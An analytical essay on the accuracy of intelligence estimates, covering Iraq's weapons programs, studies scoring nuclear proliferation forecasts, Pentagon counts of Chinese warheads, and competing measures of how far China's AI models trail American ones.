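American forces captured many of Saddam's records, including recordings of meetings with his advisers. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) uses Iraqi sources to explain Saddam's behavior. Each new admission showed that Iraq had lied before, which made the Security Council less likely to lift sanctions, but continued denial also kept the sanctions in place.

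The dilemma was clearest in 1995, when UNSCOM had strong evidence of a biological weapons program. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit it. Kamil warned that this would reopen every other file, because Iraq had built its earlier declarations around hiding the program. They compromised, and in July Iraq admitted to making biological agents in bulk but denied ever putting them into weapons, a denial that was hard to believe.

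In August 1995 Kamil defected to Jordan. Iraqi officials did not know what he would reveal, so they left boxes of secret documents on his chicken farm and steered the inspectors there. In a 2004 review that Pauly quotes, the CIA concluded that this had been "a genuine attempt to come clean" while saving face, and that major concealment had ended that year. At the time, however, it increased distrust of Iraq, because the documents revealed weapons work that the UN had not suspected. Kamil had also told his questioners that the old chemical and biological weapons were gone. The public heard that he had said the programs were continuing, and Jervis cannot explain who spread this version or why nobody corrected it.

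Washington gave Saddam little reason to cooperate. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States disagreed with countries that wanted sanctions lifted if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 a new law made removing Saddam official American policy. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In another recorded meeting, shortly before the inspectors left, he assured them that Iraq had no hidden weapons: "We have nothing; not even one screw." Braut-Hegghammer found that even some of his senior officials did not believe him.

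Saddam also had less control than outsiders assumed. When he finally ordered full cooperation, some staff refused, and ministers spent hours pleading with them. Others had hidden documents, including centrifuge designs, in their gardens, to sell them or to wait for a new regime. Pauly thinks Braut-Hegghammer blames this disorder too much and the United States, which never made a believable promise to lift sanctions, too little. Both problems could easily have existed together. Pauly acknowledges that his own theory does not explain why Saddam let inspectors return in 2002, when he had no more reason than before to expect sanctions relief.

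Another common explanation is that Saddam was bluffing because he wanted Iran and his own people to think he still had the weapons. Jervis takes this view from Duelfer and from a study of the captured records. Some UN inspectors had suggested it as early as 1992, but Pauly found no new support for it. It may explain some of the early secrecy, but it does not fit 2002 well, when Iraqi officials were trying to avoid suspicion. They considered printing their old weapons declarations in newspapers to rebut American charges, and they forbade staff to mention nerve gas in any message.

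### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a last chance to comply. A new UN inspectorate, UNMOVIC, arrived under Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA. Iraq submitted thousands of pages on its past programs but removed some details it had previously declared, because it feared someone might read them as violations. The omissions looked like concealment. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that intercepted orders to clear traces of forbidden weapons from military bases were proof of deception, but the Iraqis were probably trying to make sure that inspectors found nothing incriminating.

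By mid-March 2003, UNMOVIC had carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites and had found no active chemical or biological program. It found nothing at what was supposed to be a key biological weapons site. Inspectors saw the aluminum tubes in use as rocket parts. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range by about 30 kilometers, and Iraq was destroying them. On 7 March the IAEA reported no sign of a revived nuclear program and said the documents on the Niger deal were fake.

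None of this changed the official judgment. Analysts could argue that the inspectors had not visited the right places, since they had only had time to follow half of the leads from Britain. But the analysts had also made their belief almost impossible to disprove. In one memo, the CIA took UNSCOM's "years of fruitless searches" as a sign that the mobile factories were well hidden. When Saddam accepted new inspections, the agencies concluded that he did so partly because he was confident he could hide his weapons.

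When inspectors failed to find hidden weapons in Iraq, how much analysts should have lowered their confidence depended on how likely the inspectors were to find any that existed. Suppose an analyst was initially 90 percent sure that Iraq had hidden weapons. If the inspectors had a 50 percent chance of finding them, finding nothing would reduce the probability to 82 percent. If they had a 70 percent chance, it would fall to 73 percent. It would fall below half only if their chance was more than 89 percent. The failed searches alone would therefore have left a reasonable analyst thinking that Iraq probably had weapons. But the inspectors had also discredited some of the evidence behind the original 90 percent, particularly on the nuclear program, so the probability should have been even lower.

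Jervis suspects that intelligence officers stopped looking hard at the evidence once they saw that war was coming. When a CIA officer questioned the use of Curveball in Powell's speech, his boss replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say". *The mother of all post-mortems* (Jervis, 2017), a review of Britain's Chilcot inquiry, suggests that the same might be true of British intelligence. Jervis calls this a conjecture and adds that Iraq had shown that plausible ideas can be wrong.

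### The inquiries and the dispute over pressure

Three official inquiries examined the estimates. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee blamed "groupthink" and a habit of basing new judgments on old ones without carrying over their uncertainty. Lord Butler's inquiry in Britain, which reported the same month, found that readers thought "likely" and "probable" had different meanings, while intelligence officers used them interchangeably. In March 2005 a presidential commission led by Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a judge, criticized the American agencies for never considering that Saddam might have ended his programs.

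All three inquiries rejected the charge that political pressure had produced the estimates. Many people found this hard to accept, since the Bush administration plainly wanted evidence for war. Jervis was skeptical at first but came to agree. He points out that intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed Iraq had active weapons programs. The CIA's mistaken analysis of the tubes began in the spring of 2001, before there was much pressure. The American agencies also resisted strong pressure to say that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda, and they warned that governing Iraq after an invasion would be hard.

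Rovner (2012) argues instead that relations between policymakers and the agencies collapsed completely, and that pressure led the agencies to turn worst-case scenarios into firmer claims. The comparison with other countries is also weaker than it looks, because although their services had some information of their own, they had all learned from the same UN inspectors, and Curveball was a German source. The agencies' resistance on al-Qaeda shows that they could stand up to the White House when their analysts disagreed with it, but on weapons the analysts already believed most of what it wanted to hear.

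The agencies would therefore have held this belief without pressure, but pressure probably made them more certain of it. Jervis accepts that it discouraged criticism and encouraged excessive certainty. Secrecy had a similar effect. Senior officials saw reports from a highly placed source, apparently Iraq's foreign minister, that were too sensitive to show ordinary analysts. The reports made these officials more confident, and the analysts probably noticed. Accounts differ on what the source said.

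Politicians then went further than the estimates. Vice President Dick Cheney claimed there was solid evidence of links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, which the agencies denied. British Prime Minister Tony Blair publicized a report that Iraq could use chemical weapons within 45 minutes of an order. He did not explain that the report referred to short-range battlefield weapons, useful mainly for defense against an invasion.

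### Would better analysis have reached a different conclusion?

Jervis argues that even if the analysts had made no mistakes of method, they would and should have judged that Saddam seemed to be pursuing all three kinds of weapons and probably had some. He compares the evidence to a case strong enough to win a civil suit but not a criminal conviction. He thinks the analysts should have been much less certain and should have said how much they were inferring from Saddam's past.

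His main reason is that the wrong answer was much more plausible than the right one. Saddam had used poison gas, had run a secret bomb program, had the money and scientists to start again, and had no obvious reason to obstruct inspectors if he had nothing to hide. The truth sounded absurd; for example, Iraqi scientists would not account for some missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and feared his reaction. No critic of the war and no analyst in the Arab world had proposed an explanation close to the one historians now accept.

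The argument is convincing for chemical and biological weapons in October 2002, when no agency dissented and UN inspectors had not searched Iraq for such weapons for almost four years. It is less convincing for the nuclear program, because the State Department had the same evidence and found it insufficient. Jervis replies that the department did not say there was no program. That is true, but an NIE that called the evidence insufficient would have been very different from one that expressed high confidence. The argument is weakest for March 2003, after the inspections.

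### Did the estimate cause the war?

The National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on Iraq came too late to cause the decision to go to war. In March 2002 Bush told a group of senators that "we're taking him out". In July Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, told a senior diplomat that the president had already made up his mind. The White House had not asked for the NIE, and according to Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, neither Bush nor Rice read all of it at the time. The NIE was more useful for winning support, and Congress authorized the war about ten days after receiving it.

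The general belief that Iraq had dangerous weapons was older and more important than the document. Historians disagree about how much that belief mattered. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into a security school, which holds that Bush invaded mainly because he feared Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists, and a hegemony school, which holds that he wanted to preserve American dominance. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro take the security view, arguing on the blog Duck of Minerva that the main aim was to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons.

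The American government's fear of Iraqi weapons was real. The military took expensive precautions against chemical attack, and officials were astonished when nobody found any weapons. But Bush said privately in March 2003 that American troops would go in even if Saddam left the country, which suggests that disarmament was not his only aim. Jervis thinks a better estimate in 2002 would not have stopped the war. A more accurate picture of Iraq before September 2001 might have made it harder to argue for war, because Bush would not have come to office seeing Saddam as a strong and growing threat.

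By the time US forces withdrew in 2011, about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians had died, and the United States had spent roughly $800 billion on military operations. The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam hoped to rebuild his weapons programs once sanctions ended, so leaving him in power would have carried some risk, but sanctions and inspections had already disarmed him.

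The war also damaged trust in intelligence. Jervis writes that the public reports leaders demanded from their agencies discredited it with the public. American NIEs now explain what they mean by words such as "likely". Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear program, tried hard to avoid the mistakes of 2002, according to a review of his memoir in E-International Relations. That estimate concluded that Iran had stopped designing nuclear weapons in 2003, which made an attack on Iran harder to justify. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) reports that the dispute over Iran convinced some observers that the agencies were now trying to restrain the government.

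## 2006 to 2025: counting errors across many estimates

People remember the missile gap and Iraq's missing weapons because the estimates were wrong and the consequences were large. Correct estimates rarely prompt inquiries, so famous failures cannot show how often intelligence agencies are wrong, or whether they overestimate more often than they underestimate. Abbot Smith of the CIA admitted in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that when audiences asked for the agency's score, his answer was "usually vague and unconvincing". Since 2006 several scholars have tried to calculate a score, mostly from estimates of which countries were building nuclear weapons, but they disagree on whether overestimates or underestimates are more common.

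### Four counts of nuclear estimates

Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount counted errors by country in a study that began as a conference paper, *Misunderestimation* (2006), and appeared in a journal in 2014. For 16 of the 25 countries that may have tried to develop nuclear weapons, from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s, they judged whether American intelligence had overestimated the program's progress, underestimated it or got it about right. Koch writes in *Weapons grade* that the United States overestimated nine of the 16, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

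This method leaves out countries that never tried to build a bomb, so it doesn't count the times the agencies correctly said a country wasn't trying. A single verdict per country also works poorly for cases like Iraq, whose program the agencies underestimated before 1991 and overestimated in 2002. The verdict on North Korea now looks doubtful too. In 2010 Montgomery questioned American claims that North Korea had a developed program to enrich uranium. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges.

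Schneider (2020), in *Predicting Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, compared each of the 12 declassified American assessments of worldwide nuclear spread from 1957 to 1991 with what happened in the period it covered, usually ten years. Schneider scored only firm predictions, such as that a country "will" or "is likely to" build weapons, and ignored statements that it "might" or "could". Eight documents strongly overestimated the number of countries that would seek or acquire nuclear weapons, three slightly underestimated it, and one had errors that cancelled out.

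Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, tested 199 judgments about whether a country was seeking or would seek nuclear weapons and found that close to 80 percent were correct. The judgments came from seven National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs) from 1957 to 1966, which contained another 54 that were too vague to test. Miller converted the wording of each testable judgment into a probability. A judgment counted as correct if the probability was above 50 percent and the event happened within the forecast period, or if it was below 50 percent and the event did not happen.

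Alex Bollfrass's 2017 Princeton dissertation, *The Half-Lives of Others*, reached the most favorable result. It compared how well American, British, East German and West German intelligence followed foreign nuclear programs during the Cold War. In a summary for Good Authority, Bollfrass writes that American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, while German estimates were wrong half the time. Bollfrass also writes that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. The summary does not give the number of estimates or define an error, so the ratio is hard to compare with the other results.

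| Study | Sample | What it scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery and Mount | 16 countries, 1940s–1990s | Each country's program | 9 overestimated |
| Schneider | 12 documents, 1957–1991 | Net error in each document | 8 too high, 3 too low, 1 even |
| Miller | 199 judgments, 1957–1966 | Each judgment, right or wrong | Nearly 80% right |
| Bollfrass | Estimates by four countries' agencies, Cold War | Future, current and past nuclear activity | US and Britain over 90% right, and errors since the 1960s mostly too low |

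### Why the counts disagree

The main reason is that predicting whether a country will seek a bomb is a different task from judging how far a known program has progressed. Schneider writes that 40 to 50 countries have had the industry and skills to develop nuclear weapons. About 35 took some step towards them, and only ten built an arsenal. An analyst who expects every capable country to build an arsenal will therefore be wrong about most of them, and every error will be an overestimate.

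Once a country has a secret program, the likely error becomes underestimation, because the government hides its progress and analysts who wait for solid evidence tend to fall behind. Bollfrass notes that Pakistan and North Korea were open about wanting nuclear weapons, but American intelligence still underestimated their ability to make them.

Schneider and Miller also disagree about what counts as a correct prediction. In 1964 and 1966 the agencies predicted that India would build nuclear weapons. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 but did not then build an arsenal, so Schneider counts the predictions as wrong. Miller also credits judgments that a country would pursue weapons, and finds 83 percent of those about India correct. They differ even more over the 1974 NIE. Schneider considers it alarmist, partly because it said that Taiwan would probably have a bomb by the mid-1980s. In an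 online appendix, Miller scores 89 percent of the estimate's judgments as correct. Both can be right, because an estimate can be correct about most countries and still overstate proliferation whenever it is wrong.

The studies agree more closely about the 1960s. The number of errors of each kind can be calculated from Miller's published percentages. In the 1957 and 1958 estimates, the agencies wrongly predicted 18 times that a country would seek nuclear weapons and 4 times that a country would not. From 1960 to 1966, they made 8 errors of the first kind and 13 of the second. Schneider likewise finds that three of the five estimates from the 1960s were slightly too low. This fits Bollfrass's finding that underestimates became more common, though not by a factor of ten.

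Montgomery and Mount's result is harder to reconcile with Bollfrass's. They too looked at countries that may have had programs, where underestimates should be common, but found mostly overestimates. The studies' different counting methods may explain part of the discrepancy. Ten low estimates of one country's program could count as ten errors for Bollfrass but would produce only one verdict for Montgomery and Mount. Neither study supports a rule that officials should always adjust estimates in the same direction.

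### Why the forecasts improved after 1958

In Miller's data, the agencies were right 49 percent of the time in 1957 and 1958, and 87 percent of the time from 1960 to 1966. Always answering "no" would have been right more often than the agencies in the first period (58 percent) but much less often in the second (64 percent). Nearly all the agencies' improvement came from fewer false alarms, which fell from 42 percent of judgments to 5 percent. The share of judgments that missed a country's interest in the bomb stayed at 8 or 9 percent.

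Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their mistakes. An internal review of the 1958 estimate criticized reports from abroad for including too little about politics, and the State Department then asked its embassies for more. Accuracy rose much more for the countries the agencies had identified as intelligence targets in 1958 than for the rest. Miller also tests other explanations. Kennedy gave the subject more attention, but accuracy had improved before he took office. The Corona satellites concentrated on countries such as China, India and Israel, while the estimates that improved were mainly of Japan and American allies in Europe. Turnover on the board that supervised the estimates also seems an unlikely explanation, because the board had the same share of its 1957 members in 1960 as in 1958.

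These countries were probably easier to learn about than a hostile one would have been. American diplomats and soldiers worked closely with West Germans and Japanese, and 40 of the 199 judgments were about West Germany and Japan. The agencies also did well on Soviet allies such as Poland and Bulgaria, but Moscow was unlikely to let those countries have their own bombs.

From the 1970s, the countries of concern were mostly in the Middle East, Asia and Latin America, where the United States had fewer contacts. Schneider argues that analysts who did not know what these governments wanted inferred it from their technical progress. In 1985 the National Intelligence Council found that recent estimates had relied on "straight-line projections" of when a country could produce enough material for a bomb. These projections made a decision to build one seem inevitable. In 1982, for example, the agencies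 judged that a plant in Argentina was useful in practice only for making nuclear explosives, which Argentina never tried to make.

### False alarms that led to treaties

Some of the exaggerated forecasts had useful results. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, a committee under Roswell Gilpatric warned President Johnson that if India and Japan built bombs in response, nobody could stop the spread. Johnson then gave priority to an agreement with the Soviet Union, which led to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968. India's 1974 test produced similar warnings that more countries would follow, and the United States persuaded other exporters to agree on common limits for nuclear sales. In 1964 the intelligence agencies were much less alarmed than Gilpatric's committee. The CIA wrongly told the committee that Israel had probably decided against nuclear weapons.

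Schneider found the same pattern of overestimates even after allowing for the possibility that the forecasts look exaggerated only because the policies they inspired worked. But nobody can know exactly how many countries would have built bombs without the treaty.

Accurate warnings have not always led to action. A CIA-published review of eight nuclear programs found that when governments failed to act, a lack of timely intelligence was rarely the reason. Once the programs in North Korea, Israel, India and Pakistan were fully under way, American officials concluded, rightly or wrongly, that they had no strong means of stopping them.

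### Did analysts tell presidents what they expected to hear?

Montgomery and Mount think overestimates happen mainly because existing policy distorts analysis. In *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting*, Latham tests a similar idea by comparing secret CIA reports on the Soviet long-range nuclear arsenal with figures that became available after the Cold War. The errors were higher under more hawkish presidents, especially in longer-term forecasts.

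Latham's explanation does not require a president to ask for false reports. Suppose a president is 80 percent sure the Soviet threat is high. Suppose also that half of all intelligence directors are excellent and always right, and the other half are ordinary and right 70 percent of the time. The president expects an excellent director to report a high threat 80 percent of the time and an ordinary one to do so 62 percent of the time. The president should therefore put the chance that the director is excellent at 56 percent after a report of a high threat, but only 34 percent after a report of a low one. An ordinary director who wants to keep the job has a reason to report a high threat whatever the evidence says.

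Fear of exposure helps directors resist this temptation, because a report that proves false reveals that the director is ordinary. Exposure is less likely when nobody can check the facts, such as the number of warheads inside a missile, or when the forecast is for many years ahead.

Latham measured presidents' views partly from speeches they made before they received security clearance, because alarming intelligence could itself have made them hawkish. The result also held when Latham controlled for relations between the superpowers and for changes of CIA director. But only nine presidents held office between 1949 and 1990, so a few unusual cases could strongly influence the result.

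The theory that analysts adjust their estimates to please the president fits only some of the best-known cases. The low missile forecasts under Johnson matched his administration's public view, but the high ones under Eisenhower contradicted his own.

### Overconfidence among officials

A forecaster can also be wrong by being too certain. Researchers measure this with calibration, which compares the probabilities a person gives with how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 90 percent chance, about 90 of them will happen.

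Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, measured the calibration of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partners. The officials were students at four national security colleges, run by Canada, Norway, the United States and NATO. They made 63,130 judgments in total, each answering 30 to 40 questions such as how likely it was that NATO members spent more on defense than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 58 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

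Friedman also calculated Brier scores. For each answer, this score is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability given and *o* is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers "50 percent" to everything scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68 percent of them did worse than 0.25.

The officials had some knowledge, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit. When they gave numerical answers, the statements they rated 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time, for an average score of about 0.35. Answering 57 percent instead would have improved that score to about 0.245.

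The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they read. For example, Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 questions they added up to 110. This may help explain why analysts who ask "Is Iraq building centrifuges?" find more support for the idea than those who ask what the aluminum tubes are for. The same bias could also lead analysts to underestimate a threat, because those who ask whether a rival has given up an arms race may be too ready to believe that it has.

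These were quick answers to a survey, whereas finished estimates go through weeks of argument. The difficulty of the questions also matters, because most people look overconfident on a test full of surprising facts. Other studies of working analysts have had mixed results. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East, in which the analysts were underconfident.

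Miller's figures allow a rough comparison between finished American estimates and the judgments of officials in Friedman's survey. In 1957 and 1958, events the agencies treated as certain happened only 6 times out of 14, a worse record than that of Friedman's officials. From 1960 to 1966, such events happened 29 times out of 31. Events the agencies rated at about 75 percent happened 76 percent of the time. Friedman advises readers to treat an outcome called likely as closer to 60 percent than 90. That would have improved the estimates of the 1950s but worsened those of the 1960s, so a reader needs to know the forecaster's record before applying this correction.

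Feedback seems to help. Friedman had some officials spend two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier groups before answering. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). This was a real improvement for so little effort, but they would still have scored better by answering "50 percent" every time.

### China's warheads since 2020

The Pentagon published its first estimate of the number of Chinese nuclear warheads in its 2020 annual report to Congress on China's military, and it has since revised both the estimate and its forecasts.

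| Report | Warheads at the time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Low 200s | At least double within ten years |
| 2021 | — | Up to 700 by 2027 and at least 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2022 | More than 400 | About 1,500 by 2035, at the same pace |
| 2023 | More than 500 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2024 | More than 600 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| 2025 | Low 600s | More than 1,000 by 2030 |

In 2020 the Pentagon forecast that China would at least double its arsenal in ten years, but by the Pentagon's own count the doubling took about two. The words "at least" made the forecast strictly correct, but anyone who planned for about 400 warheads in 2030 was badly misled. In 2021 outside researchers using commercial satellite images found some 300 new missile silos under construction in China, and the Pentagon raised its forecast sharply that year. American analysts had made a similar mistake in the 1960s,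 when they expected the Soviet Union to be content with a few hundred missiles.

Part of the apparent growth may come from a low starting figure. In late 2020 the Federation of American Scientists estimated the Chinese stockpile at about 350 warheads. It counted all warheads, while the Pentagon counted only those it considered operational. Satellites can photograph silos but not the warheads that might go in them, so no independent count exists to check either estimate.

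It is too early to judge the forecast for 2030. The report published in December 2025 said that the stockpile had stayed in the low 600s through 2024 because production had slowed. To reach 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to add about 65 warheads a year, which is fewer than the roughly 90 a year implied by the Pentagon's figures for 2020 to 2024 but more than it seems to have added most recently. The forecast of 1,500 by 2035 extended the earlier pace in a straight line, a method the National Intelligence Council criticized in 1985.

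These forecasts already influence American plans. Albessard (2026) quotes two former Biden administration officials, Vipin Narang and Pranay Vaddi, who argue that the United States has never had to deter several nuclear-armed great powers at once. They conclude that it will need "more, different, and better nuclear capabilities". China is expanding its arsenal, but how many more weapons the United States would need depends partly on whether China reaches 1,000 warheads and keeps building.

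## 2017 to 2026: estimates of China's AI progress

Since 2022, published estimates have put China anywhere from five years behind the United States in AI to level with it. In the spring of 2026 alone, estimates of the American lead included two months, seven months, eight months and 2.7 percent.

Most of these figures came from AI companies, outside researchers and a testing center in the US Commerce Department, and few came from intelligence agencies. Those making the estimates had better evidence than analysts had during the missile gap, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run and test them. The estimates differed mainly because they tested different skills and defined the lead differently.

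### Alarm after the 2017 plan

In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan alarmed Americans, although it was good evidence only of what Chinese leaders wanted and poor evidence of what Chinese companies could build. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says that the defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the moment to the space race in a sponsored magazine article. The same year Sam Altman, a founder of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the mental work that people can. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was just a sales pitch.

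In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, warned that the United States was not prepared for Chinese competition and called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

People still disagree about what China is aiming for. Just Security quotes a 2025 assessment by the Director of National Intelligence that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030. Transformer notes that China's main AI policy, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI and is mostly about using AI throughout the economy. Both can be right, since a government can want to lead in AI without racing to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they are pursuing AGI, but with far less money than their American rivals.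 Americans who assume that Beijing is racing to build AGI may be mirror-imaging.

### DeepSeek R1 and the six-million-dollar figure

By the end of 2022 many Americans were confident again. In October the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and in November OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026), some experts at the time put the American lead at three years or more. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) gives a figure of up to five years.

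Those estimates now look too high. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many test results into one score, finds that a Chinese model first surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4 appeared. That is the largest gap in its data, which begin in 2023.

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1, first released four months earlier. Many journalists and investors believed that DeepSeek had built R1 for less than $6 million, while American companies were spending billions. A week after the release, Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day because investors feared that AI would need far fewer chips.

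The figure came from DeepSeek's technical paper on V3, the earlier model from which it built R1. The company had used about 2.8 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, for a total of about $5.6 million. The paper stated that this left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the price of buying the chips. People who compared it with American budgets were comparing the cost of one training run with the cost of running a whole company. DeepSeek had been efficient, but much less so than the comparison suggested.

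R1 was also weak evidence that China could do without American chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that mistakes in the 2022 export rules let Nvidia sell China slightly modified versions of its best chips, including the H800. A country with fewer chips can still put enough of them into one project to produce an excellent model, but it will have more trouble running many experiments at once or serving hundreds of millions of users.

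The same RAND commentary, written in April 2025, predicted that China would probably match American models that year, but China did not. In September the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing center, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20 percent more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In December CAISI judged that Kimi K2 Thinking, by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was the best Chinese model at the time of its release, but it was still behind American models released in May and August on software engineering and cyber tasks. Estimators surprised by R1 seem to have expected China to keep catching up at the same speed.

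### Counting Huawei's chips

Estimates of Chinese computing power have been less consistent than estimates of Chinese models, because outsiders can download and test many of the models but can't examine chip production that way. Huawei makes the Ascend, China's leading AI chip. RAND estimates that before September 2024 Huawei used a proxy company to obtain about 3 million Ascend dies, the silicon pieces that do the computing, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Together they would match the computing power of about a million Nvidia H100s, a leading chip of 2023. Gregory Allen of CSIS had put the number of dies at more than 2 million.

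In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Huawei's stockpile of dies may explain much of this difference. Its newer Ascend chips contain two dies each, so 3 million dies would be enough for 1.5 million chips even if Chinese factories made no new dies. Forecasts therefore depend heavily on whether they count those chips as production, much as estimates in 1960 depended on whether analysts counted Soviet missiles or launchers.

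Comparisons of total computing power vary for similar reasons. RAND gives the United States about ten times as much as China, but its own chart shows 77 percent of the world total against 12 percent, a ratio of about six. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that found 74 percent against 14, or about five to one. David Feith, a former State Department official, compares single chips and calls Nvidia's best five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. He expects the gap could grow to 17 times by 2027. The press also reports a ratio of 25 to 1, which compares the computing power that the two companies' chips deliver in one year. All of these figures favor the United States, but people can choose among them to make its lead look larger or smaller.

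### How CAISI measures the lag

CAISI treats AI models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50 percent chance of solving the task. CAISI estimates both numbers by giving many models the same tasks, recording which tasks each model solves, and finding the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. This approach comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed to score human tests.

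Two models are easier to compare using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Under this formula, the odds are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's cancels δ, so the ratio depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI then converts abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds.

The best-known result concerns DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026. CAISI (2026) gave it 800 points and gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. That 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task 50 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time. If V4 Pro's success rate is 10 percent, GPT-5.5's would be about 61 percent, and if V4 Pro's is 90 percent, GPT-5.5's would be 99 percent. The same difference in ability can therefore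 produce a large or small gap in success rates, depending on how hard the test is.

CAISI converts the gap in scores into months by plotting the scores of each country's best models against their release dates and drawing a trend line for each country. It then finds how much earlier the American line reached the Chinese model's level. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months before, so CAISI reported a lag of about eight months.

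CAISI put the margin of error on V4's score at 28 points. The American frontier had climbed roughly 460 points in eight months, or 58 a month, so 28 points represents about two weeks of progress. The choice of tests creates more uncertainty. CAISI weights five areas equally: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The formula also gives each model a single ability score, although V4 was much better at some things than at others.

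### Four figures for one spring

| Source | What it compared | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 and American models, on tests that DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI | V4 and American models, on nine tests, two of them held-out | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | The best models of each country since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Stanford's AI Index | Users' ratings of each country's best model | 2.7 percent |

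By DeepSeek's own tests, V4 was about as good as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were then two months old. CAISI's results show where this was true. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved, with three mathematics contests averaged into one row.

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contests | Public | 98 | 94 | 96 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96 | 91 | 90 |
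| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (software) | Held-out | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (reasoning) | Held-out | 79 | 63 | 46 |

V4 beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and nearly matched it in science, but fell well behind on the two held-out benchmarks, whose questions the testers keep private so that developers cannot train on them. V4 may have seen some of the public questions, or many like them, during training. That cannot fully explain the results, because V4 also did badly on the hacking test, which is public. DeepSeek's tests probably also suited its model.

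CAISI ran the science test itself and got the same result as DeepSeek, so there is no sign that DeepSeek invented its scores. However, CAISI chose its set of tests before seeing the results, which DeepSeek probably did not. CAISI's figure is therefore the better estimate of overall ability, although DeepSeek's was reasonable to use for mathematics alone.

Epoch AI's figure of seven months is an average over several years. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI calculates how long ago the best American model was at the level of the best Chinese model. The result has ranged from four months to 14. The average includes the long wait for a Chinese model to match GPT-4, so it is not an estimate for the spring of 2026, and it agrees with CAISI's figure partly by chance. The measured gap also grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model is released, so an estimate made just before a major Chinese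 release can be months higher than one made just after it.

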